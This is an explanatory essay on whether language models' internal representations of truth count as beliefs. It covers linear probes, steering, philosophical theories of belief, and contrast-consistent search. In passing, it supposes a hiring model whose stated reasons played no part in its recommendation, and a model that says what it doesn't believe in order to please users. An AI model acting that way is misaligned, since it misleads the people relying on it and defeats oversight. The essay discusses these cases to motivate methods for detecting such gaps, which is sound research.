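# Do Language Models' Internal Representations of Truth Count as Beliefs?

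## What is a truth representation, and what is a propositional attitude?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can often use to tell whether the sentence is true. Some researchers call what they find in these numbers the model's beliefs. Whether that is the right word is a question for the philosophy of mind as much as for computer science, and it also matters in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine employers who let a model interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. The model will give reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons may have played no part in producing it. A reliable way to identify what the model takes to be true would help employers detect this.

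The dispute draws on two bodies of ideas that rarely appear together: how these programs work inside, and how philosophers sort states of mind.

### From text to activations

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. The program first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting list of numbers, and each layer transforms that list in turn using arithmetic. The list that the model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text is called an activation. In current models, an activation has many thousands of entries.

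Herrmann and Levinstein use the prompt "New Orleans is in". At every layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the list for "in" comes to include information from "New", "Orleans" and "is". A small network then transforms each token's list separately. Information never moves back to earlier tokens or lower layers. The model computes its prediction only from the last token's list at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction must reach that list. The model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "Louisiana" and almost zero to "banana". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

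Training sets the weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. They repeat this on up to trillions of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the result as a completion engine, good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. To make an assistant, developers fine-tune the model on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers. Researchers also fine-tune models in experiments, for instance to implant a false fact and test how deeply the model absorbs it.

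A model's persona is the character it speaks as. Training can set the persona, and so can a prompt, such as one that asks for a medieval physician. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reviews one account in which a model continually adopts whichever persona suits the context because it learned to predict text by many different writers.

Training a system to predict tokens doesn't rule out its representing truth. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of treating the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what it does the "redescription fallacy". Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it produced animals that track the truth about some things because doing so helps them reproduce. Likewise, a network may be better at predicting "Louisiana" if it keeps track of where cities are. Researchers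 have to look inside a given network to find out whether it does.

### Probes, truth directions and steering

A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the simplest version, the linear probe, to Alain and Bengio's work on image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell later trained probes to predict whether a statement is true. To train such a probe, researchers collect sentences whose truth or falsehood is undisputed, run each one through the model, and save an activation from a chosen layer. They label each activation "true" or "false" and train the probe to predict the label from the activation alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

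They also offer a toy example, in which an activation has only two entries, so that each sentence becomes a point on a sheet of graph paper. With some invented numbers it looks like this:

| Sentence | Label | Activation | Sum of entries minus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 2) | 1 |
| Seven is larger than two | true | (5, 4) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (0, 1) | −3 |
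| Two is larger than seven | false | (2, −1) | −3 |

The true points average (4, 3) and the false points average (1, 0). The arrow from the false average to the true one is (3, 3), which points up and to the right at 45 degrees. This is the truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false sentences separate. The midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 1.5), whose entries add up to 4. A probe can therefore add a point's two entries, subtract 4, and classify the sentence as true if the result is above zero.

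A new sentence, "Oslo is in Norway", produces the activation (4, 1.5). Its score is 4 + 1.5 − 4 = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as true. Many probes convert the score *s* into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which gives about 0.82 for a score of 1.5. This number measures how strongly the probe classifies the sentence as true, but it isn't, at least not yet, anyone's degree of confidence that Oslo is in Norway.

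Real activations may not be this tidy, and a single straight line may not distinguish true from false for every kind of sentence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that, at some layers, label true negated sentences false and false ones true.

Even a probe that perfectly sorts true statements from false ones shows only that the model's activations contain the information. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. A probe might be able to tell from an activation whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, even if the model makes no use of that information. If researchers erase the information and the model starts to get its verbs wrong, they have evidence that the model was relying on it.

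The corresponding test for truth is steering, which means changing activations while the model runs to see how its output changes. In the toy example, a researcher could subtract the arrow (3, 3) from Oslo's point. That moves the point to (1, −1.5), with a score of −4.5, well into the false side, and the remaining layers compute from the altered values. Unlike fine-tuning, steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect lasts only as long as the intervention.

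Herrmann and Levinstein describe a way to test whether a model uses its representation of truth. The prompt concerns someone who is leaving the house in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Without intervention, the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model switches to the newspaper, the state they pushed probably affects what it recommends.

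A truth representation is an internal state that varies with whether a sentence is true and that the model may use. Whether the model does use it has to be established case by case. Herrmann and Levinstein's stricter definition requires the model to use the state, together with other information, to work out its output. Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. This requires an account of what the state is supposed to track, which a high probe score doesn't provide.

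### One content, five attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives reports of mental states the form "S A that P", as in "Ahmed (S) hopes (A) that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life (P)". P gives the content, which is what the state represents about the world. A gives the propositional attitude, which is how the person relates to that content. The attitude can change while the content stays the same, so someone else may doubt or fear what Ahmed hopes. According to Myers's *Imaginative Beliefs*, a belief and a supposition with the same content may differ only in attitude.

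The difference matters a good deal for machines. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a system that believes an earthquake has occurred with one that has an earthquake as its goal. The two attitudes have much the same content, but the second system is more dangerous.

On a widely held view, attitudes differ in their functional role, that is, in what typically causes them and what they cause in turn. For example, Nadia, who runs a roofing crew from an office without windows, could have different attitudes toward the content that it is raining.

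Belief is taking a content to be true, in a way that responds to evidence and guides thought and action generally. Suppose a woman comes in soaked one morning and believes that it is raining. When she goes out for lunch, she takes an umbrella because she has this belief and wants to stay dry. The belief also leads her to conclude that the scaffolding is slippery and to tell a caller that it's raining, and she gives it up if she steps out into sunshine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes believing that it is raining as typically involving a disposition to treat that content as true wherever it is relevant to one's reasoning.

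On another day, Nadia has only heard a drumming noise, which could be the ventilation, and she has a credence of 0.7 that it is raining. A credence is a degree of confidence in a content, usually given as a probability. The standard way to connect it to behaviour is through a bet. If Nadia is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it is raining and nothing if it isn't, she will pay up to 70 cents for it. With a credence of 0.9, she would pay up to 90 cents.

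Supposing something means treating it as true for the sake of argument, without holding that it is true. For example, a roofer planning for bad weather on a cloudless day might suppose that it is raining and work out what follows. Her conclusion is a conditional, "if it is raining, the crew can't lay felt", and she sends nobody home because she doesn't believe it is raining.

Pretence is speaking or acting as if a content were true within a game, story or role. When Nadia's nephew declares that the sofa is a ship in a storm, she opens an umbrella in the dry living room and orders him to bail. The pretended rain guides what she does inside the game, but she doesn't get up to shut the real windows. Philosophers disagree about which mental states explain this behaviour. According to PhilPapers' *Imagination and Pretense*, some think that pretending requires imagination, while others think that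 beliefs and desires can explain it. On the second view, Nadia plays along because she knows how people behave in storms and wants to amuse the boy. Those who treat imagination as distinct from belief and desire often describe it as an attitude in which a person "regards P as fictional", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject.

Acceptance is treating a content as a premise for action in a given context, for practical reasons, whether or not one believes it. Nadia's firm has a rule to treat it as raining until somebody has gone outside to check. Nobody has, and Nadia thinks it is probably dry. She would turn down an even-money bet on rain, but she keeps the crew off the roof, so she accepts that it is raining without believing it. Acceptance is more under her control than belief, because she can decide to work from the rule's premise but can't simply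 decide to be convinced of it. A person can also believe something without accepting it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief, a person about to climb a ladder already believes that it is stable but won't accept that it is before checking, because so much depends on it.

An observer who saw Nadia only while she reasoned that rain would mean no roofing felt could not tell whether she believed it would rain or was only supposing it, because the inference is the same either way. Similarly, an open umbrella is consistent with both belief and pretence, and an idle crew with both belief and acceptance. To tell these attitudes apart, an observer has to check whether the state still influences her in other situations, after the argument or game is over, and whether contrary evidence removes it.

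### Stored beliefs and active judgements

Nadia believes that Paris is in France even while she is asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional or standing belief; "stored belief" is a plainer term. When somebody asks her about Paris and the thought comes to mind, she makes an active judgement, which philosophers call an occurrent belief. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, stored attitudes would lie in the weights and active ones in the activations.

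The mapping fits how the models run. A model that nobody is using has no activations, but it still has the weights that would make it complete "Paris is in" with "France". Researchers can alter what the weights store. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, they found the middle layer that mattered most when a model completed sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changed it so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

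Some candidate judgements have no corresponding stored belief. If a user types that it is raining in Oslo this morning, the model's weights contain no information about it. The activations can carry the information during the conversation, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard model retains none of it in its weights afterwards. Because a probe takes activations as its input, it detects at best an active judgement. To attribute a stored belief, researchers would need further evidence, such as the same probe result across many prompts that bring up the same content.

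It is harder to determine which attitude a truth representation belongs to than where the representation is located. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use a probe with three possible outputs, interpreting "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspension of belief. This working definition is clear and makes measurement possible. But the probe was trained on labels that record whether a sentence is true, false or neither, not whether the model believes it, supposes it or accepts it for now. Chalmers sees a related limit, that probing suits belief-like attitudes but has no obvious extension to goals or probabilities. Even "belief-like" covers many attitudes. A model that treated sentences as true only during a task, or only while speaking as a certain persona, could well produce activations that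 separate along the same line. The probe's output alone may therefore not show which attitude, if any, the model has.

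## What do theories of belief require of an internal state?

How much an internal representation of truth counts towards belief depends on what belief is. Under two of the three main philosophical theories, a system can believe something whatever its internal states are like.

### Inner states and outward patterns

According to representationalism, a person who believes that Paris is in France has an internal state with that content, and the state plays the right part in causing what she thinks and does. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) calls this probably the dominant theory in recent academic philosophy, although its author favours a rival. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes its version from Jerry Fodor, who set three conditions. The states must be able to fit the world or fail to fit it, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations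 that people ordinarily make about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. For example, people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

Truth representations matter most on this theory, because probing and steering together can provide evidence of a state's content and its effects. But even a representationalist needn't require a state that marks sentences as true. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. So Othello-GPT has a state that represents a square as black, but it may have no further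 state that marks the sentence "this square is black" as true. Similarly, a small child can believe that it is raining without any notion of a true sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires a system to tag sentences as true or false.

Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern in what someone would do and think across many circumstances. Ruth Marcus, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, held that a person believes something if she is disposed to act as if it were so, given her desires, needs and situation. A woman who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet, so a dispositionalist has to work out her beliefs and desires together. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his account a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but has no experiences is a borderline case.

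According to interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a system has beliefs if an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Without further limits, a thermometer might count as having beliefs, so Dennett required that treating the system as an agent explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

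Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply all three theories to the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant, or agent, is a program that records its observations in a text file, selects the relevant entries and uses a language model to turn them into a plan. One agent, whose starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked each what activities to include. An interpretationist would struggle to explain those conversations without mentioning the party, and a dispositionalist would point to the same behaviour. A representationalist could point to the sentences in the text file, which have content and help cause the agent's behaviour. If those sentences are the agent's beliefs, then its beliefs are in the text file rather than in the language model's activations, where researchers probe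 for them.

For dispositionalists and interpretationists, a truth representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. If a model's activations separated true from false sentences perfectly at one layer, but this difference had no effect on its advice, inferences or answers, the model would not have the corresponding beliefs under either theory. On these theories, an internal state can at most explain why a system has its dispositions, and so help researchers predict its behavior in untested situations.

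Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief need no internal representation of truth, but they look for one because of the evidence available for language models. An economist can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks is true. Researchers can't pay a language model, and it might not care about money, but they can read and alter every number inside it. Behavioural evidence was more limited in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could write that such models do no long-term planning. The coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe provide a good deal of behaviour to interpret, because they split a goal into parts, write and test programs across many files, and revise the plan when a test fails.

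### From representation to belief

A representationalist still has to say which internal states qualify. Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria for when a language model represents a property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. For grammar, researchers can easily test the second criterion by altering the information in the activations and checking whether the model's verbs change to match.

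The third criterion, that a representation can be wrong, is disputed. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation can omit the criterion. The dispute hardly matters for representations of truth, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark a false one as true, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe. But the possibility of error doesn't distinguish belief from other states either. A roofer who sees a blue sky and supposes that it is raining also misrepresents the weather, without believing that it is raining.

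Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for a representation that is specifically belief-like. Two of them, accuracy and use, correspond to Harding's information and use. The other two, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in her list.

**Accuracy** requires that a probe's readings be mostly correct on questions whose answers the model ought to know. If most of a model's supposed beliefs were false and its performance didn't suffer, something other than belief would explain its success. Davidson applied a similar principle to people. He argued that someone trying to understand a stranger's language has to start by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about plain matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. The assumption need not extend to harder subjects such as monetary policy.

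Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model fed only falsehoods might still draw sensible conclusions from them. They chose truth largely because it is easier to test. But researchers can test it only on settled claims, where truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe could score well by detecting any of these. The test also can't include the claims on which people would most like to know a model's view, such as the claim that Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

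**Coherence** requires the states to be logically consistent with one another. If a probe reads a credence of 0.9 that Paris is in France, it should read about 0.1 for the claim that Paris is not in France. It should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without this consistency, we can't tell what the model's view is. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answers. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1.

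The weakness of coherence on its own is a matter of simple probability. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that for any sentence *x* and any property *P* that a sentence may have,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not-*x* or not-*P*) = 1.

If the probability that a sentence is both true and widely believed is 0.7, then the probability that it is false or not widely believed is 0.3, and the two sum to 1, as they should. A probe that tracks whether sentences are both true and widely believed could therefore pass this check. Further rules of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth but would leave many, including truth in a story. If a novel describes a complete and consistent world, "true in the novel" obeys the same logic as "true".

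A representation of truth should be uniform, meaning that the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and people's job prospects. It would fall short if truth lay along the same line for every subject but the direction from false to true were reversed for sentences about numbers. Uniformity would let researchers train a probe on questions whose answers they know and then apply it to questions whose answers they don't. It would prove little by itself, because a model might also uniformly encode something other than truth, such as how often people assert a sentence.

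**Use.** The model should rely on the state, together with its other information, as a believer relies on a belief. Steering can provide evidence of this, for example if pushing the model's representation of "it is raining" towards falsity made it recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. But no single pattern of behaviour indicates belief. A model trying to inform its user and one trying to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. Models also use many states that aren't beliefs, such as the one that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

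Of the four standards, use and coherence come closest to describing belief itself, and both have long histories in decision theory. Accuracy helps explain why belief is worth having, but researchers test for truth rather than reasonableness because truth is what they can measure. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves call uniformity "pragmatic", and what counts as uniform changes as decoding methods improve. They say a model that tracked the truth by different means in different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them. A failure of uniformity may therefore reflect the limits of researchers' probes more than the model itself.

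Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. People contradict themselves and still have beliefs, and it would be odd to require more of a machine. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly set no pass mark, and say that the better a representation does on the four standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. But a high score may not distinguish a belief from a premise that the model accepted just for the task. Such a premise might be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and thoroughly used, and none of the standards tests whether the model would drop it once the task was over.

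### The argument from prediction

Some writers think that a language model couldn't meet such standards even in principle. The best-known argument is in Shanahan (2022), *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it will continue with "the Shire", and given "Twinkle twinkle", with "little star". To a human reader, the first involves a fact about the world, the second a fact about a fiction, and the third only the wording of a rhyme. Shanahan argues that the model does the same thing in all three cases, working out which words are likely to come next given the statistics of human text. On this view, a model that predicts the word "Burundi" after a phrase about Rwanda's southern neighbour needn't know where Burundi is.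 The model may store knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it.

Shanahan concluded from this that whatever mechanisms a model uses to predict text "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses an aim with the means of achieving it, which is close to the mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about the firms she invests in. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes the related point that someone determined to describe a model at the lowest level could say that it doesn't predict words either and only performs calculations. If there are good reasons to describe the model as predicting words, they may also be reasons to describe it in even higher-level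 terms.

The reply successfully answers the claim that models *cannot* be sensitive to truth, but it doesn't show that they are. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work on evolution describing cases where accurate beliefs bring no advantage, or where an organism does better without forming beliefs at all, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. They also admit that they haven't answered the part of the challenge about whether a language model's predictions come from anything that deserves to be called a model of the world. Shanahan's three examples suggest checking whether an internal state responds the same way to Armstrong on the Moon and Frodo in the Shire. If it does, it may be tracking what the text supports rather than what is true.

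In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) later denied wanting to say what language models "really" are. He asks instead when the word "belief" is apt, and says it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. For example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look in and report back. A bare model, which only turns text into probabilities, is far from this. A chatbot is a little closer, and the word needs less caution still as developers add vision, web access, the ability to run code and a robot's body.

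### Does any state of a model aim at truth?

One can accept Levinstein and Herrmann's point and still deny, on subtler grounds, that language models have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume that language models represent the world. They say belief differs from other representations in its standard of correctness, which is truth. Imagining that I am the head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective just because I am not, but believing it would be, even if the belief made me more confident in the kitchen.

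On their account, pretraining sets a different standard. Its purpose is to match the probabilities of words in a body of text, and a state inside the model does its job if it helps with that. Even a complete internal representation of the world would have the function of helping to predict the text. If a simpler but false representation predicted the text better, it would be doing what it was supposed to do. The means-end reply therefore supports the claim that the model's representations are often true, but not that they are supposed to be true.

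The comparison with natural selection raises a problem for this argument. If every part of a system inherits the standard of the process that shaped it, human beliefs should be judged by whether they aid reproduction, and their truth is incidental. One way to avoid this conclusion is to give a part its own function, fixed by the particular way it helps. Goldstein and Levinstein describe theories of this kind, on which a state in a toad's visual system represents small, dark, moving objects because it helped toads catch flies by responding to such objects. A state in a language model could likewise have the function of tracking where cities are, because it improved predictions by tracking this. If such a state matched a popular myth instead of the facts, it would work correctly by the standard of prediction but be faulty as a belief, because its function is to track the facts.

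Hofweber and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to all models. They argue that when developers fine-tune a model on human ratings that reward truthfulness, truth may become part of the standard for the model's states, which would make those states beliefs. A camera feeding the model images might do the same, as might training text chosen for being true. Shanahan argued in 2022 that fine-tuning changes less, because the model still estimates which words are likely to come next, but with a bias towards words that the raters would approve of. Hofweber and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own argument, since raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera shows only how things look.

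Their view is awkward for anyone hoping to find beliefs with a probe. They hold that text that merely happens to be true doesn't give a model's states the aim of truth, but that the same text might if it were selected for its truth. Two models could then have identical weights and activations, and behave alike in every situation, even though only one of them had beliefs. No measurement of the models could tell them apart. This difference is irrelevant if we ascribe beliefs to explain and predict what a system does, but it may matter a great deal if we ascribe them to say when a system has made a mistake by its own standards.

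### Answering to the world

One of Shanahan's requirements still applies despite the reply about means and ends. Shanahan holds that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless the believer can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. A truth representation could be accurate and in constant use by the model without meeting this condition.

The philosopher Grace Helton similarly argues that you have a belief only if you ought to change it when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A deployed model's weights are usually frozen, so it may seem that it can't change its beliefs and therefore has none. Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss this argument, answer that models do learn within a conversation. They cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2, an early language model, improved with each example in its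 prompt much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. As they recognise, this answer covers only the active judgements in a model's activations, so Helton's argument may still show that the judgements stored in its weights aren't beliefs.

Learning from a prompt also doesn't fully meet Shanahan's condition, because a prompt contains whatever the user typed. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message comes closer, since the message depends on what the program actually did. But then the whole system, including its tools and files, is what responds to the world, and Shanahan insists on distinguishing that system from the language model inside it. A probe measures the language model, so anyone who uses one to ascribe beliefs to the agent needs to explain how the state it detects changes when the error message comes in.

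### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein reach separate conclusions about whether language models represent the world and whether they act as believers do. They are confident that models represent the world, and argue that models meet five conditions for representation taken from the philosophical literature. The first two are that internal states carry information about the world and affect what the system does, as Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board and affect its moves. The third is that reasoning with the states should follow familiar patterns. The fourth is that relations among the states should mirror relations among the things represented. For example, in an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, GPT-3 was given grids containing a single 1 among zeros, with labelled examples only for northerly and easterly positions, and could then label southerly and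 westerly ones. The fifth is that something like natural selection should have shaped the states, and they argue that training qualifies.

Goldstein and Levinstein report reservations about these results. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules, with no simple method behind them. A robot vacuum cleaner may also meet some of the conditions to some degree. And representing a board or a compass is less than representing a sentence as true. They note that researchers disagree about whether existing studies have found any representations of truth.

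They leave open whether language models act in the way belief requires. A model can do many things through text, and they see no reason to deny beliefs to a person who could act only by typing. Coding agents also carry out long plans skilfully. But an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session typically starts with no memory of the last, and the stages of training may leave a mix of tendencies rather than the settled set of desires an interpreter would look for. They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour.

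They sketch two replies. The first is that each session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent that plays chess on Tuesday isn't the one that wrote poetry on Monday. Researchers who pool probe readings from thousands of separate prompts would then be averaging over thousands of believers. The second is that a single lasting aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model often says what it doesn't believe. Its words would then be a poor guide to its beliefs, and most of the evidence would have to come from its internal states.

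## Do probes find truth, or something that goes along with it?

Probes are the main way to look for beliefs inside a model, and they can sort many true sentences from false ones. It is harder to show that they detect truth, because true sentences usually have other properties that a probe could detect instead.

### Probes trained on labelled sentences

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). Roughly half were true. They ran the statements through OPT, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and trained small neural networks as probes to predict from an activation whether a statement was true. They trained on five subjects at a time and tested on the sixth, so that a probe relying on a quirk of sentences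 about cities would do badly on animals. The probes did fairly well on the subjects they hadn't been trained on.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the exercise on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the subject and the layer. They then negated some of the sentences, so "The earth orbits the sun", labeled true, became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", labeled false. Anyone who believes the first sentence should disbelieve the second, so a probe that detects what the model believes should work on both. The ranges below cover three layers near the end of the network.

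| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, after training without negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after training that included their plain versions and negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%, so a score of 37% means the probe was detecting a real pattern, but one that usually gave the wrong answer when the sentence contained "not". It may have responded to whether the earth is associated with orbiting the sun, which it is in both sentences. The extra training data helped surprisingly little, given that it contained the plain version of every fact in the test.

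Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes probably hadn't found a representation of truth, but one may still have existed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe on negated sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and tested it on other negated sentences. For Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model, this probe separated true from false as well as a probe for the original sentences did. The activations contained the information, and the earlier failure was due to the probe. But a probe that needs new labelled examples for each kind of sentence is little help with sentences that nobody can label.

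### Correlates of truth

Researchers can deal with negation by adding enough negated sentences to the training data. Other confusions are harder to remove. Levinstein and Herrmann compare them to a familiar problem in image recognition. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the program may learn to recognise grass and sand instead of the animals, and it will then call a cow on a beach a camel. The remedy is to add pictures of cows on beaches to the training data.

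It is hard to test whether a probe tracks truth or something that goes along with it, because researchers can label only settled claims, and on those truth tends to coincide with other properties. Even "France is hexagonal" is too debatable to use. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could have tracked and still done well on the data they used, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". If the labels contain popular errors, a probe for popular belief might score higher than a probe for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable.

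Researchers can separate some of these properties from truth. For example, they have collected many common misconceptions, which are widely believed but false. Separating truth from what reliable texts state is much harder, because researchers usually learn that a reliable text is wrong from another text they consider more reliable, and the model may well have been trained on that text too.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. Reversing everything he says produces excellent forecasts, but he doesn't believe them and will keep buying the wrong shares. Similarly, using labels trains a probe to get the right answer from whatever is in the activations, whether or not the model draws the same conclusion from it.

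### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a method that needs no labels. They worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings would produce errors the raters couldn't detect. Labels written by the same people would have the same problems. So they looked for something in the activations with the properties that truth must have, regardless of which statements are true.

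Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true. Call the number for a statement *p*⁺ and the number for its negation *p*⁻. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

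loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and grows as the sum of the two numbers moves away from 1. The second measures confidence and is small only if at least one of the numbers is close to 0.

Suppose an untrained probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.8 and "Paris is not in France" 0.3. The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. Other outputs for the same pair give these results:

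| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9604 | 0.0001 | 0.9605 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The first two rows show why the method needs both terms. Without the confidence term, a probe could output 0.5 for every sentence, and without the consistency term it could classify every sentence as false. The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers about Paris. So CCS can divide sentences into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. The loss also pushes outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure, which is why Levinstein and Herrmann say the outputs can't be read as the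 model's credences.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, on subjects from film reviews to common sense. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to belief, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the model to continue in the same way. This did not affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently still carried information about the right answers when the model's output got worse.

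CCS may not find that something in general, however. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple sentences and their negations, the loss was almost zero but the accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half the sentences of each kind were true, so the probe was detecting the word "not". A negation detector satisfies the loss as well as a truth detector does, because it confidently gives opposite answers to a sentence and its negation. Subtracting the averages did not prevent this, although it should have.

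Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, there is a probe with zero loss. It gives the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

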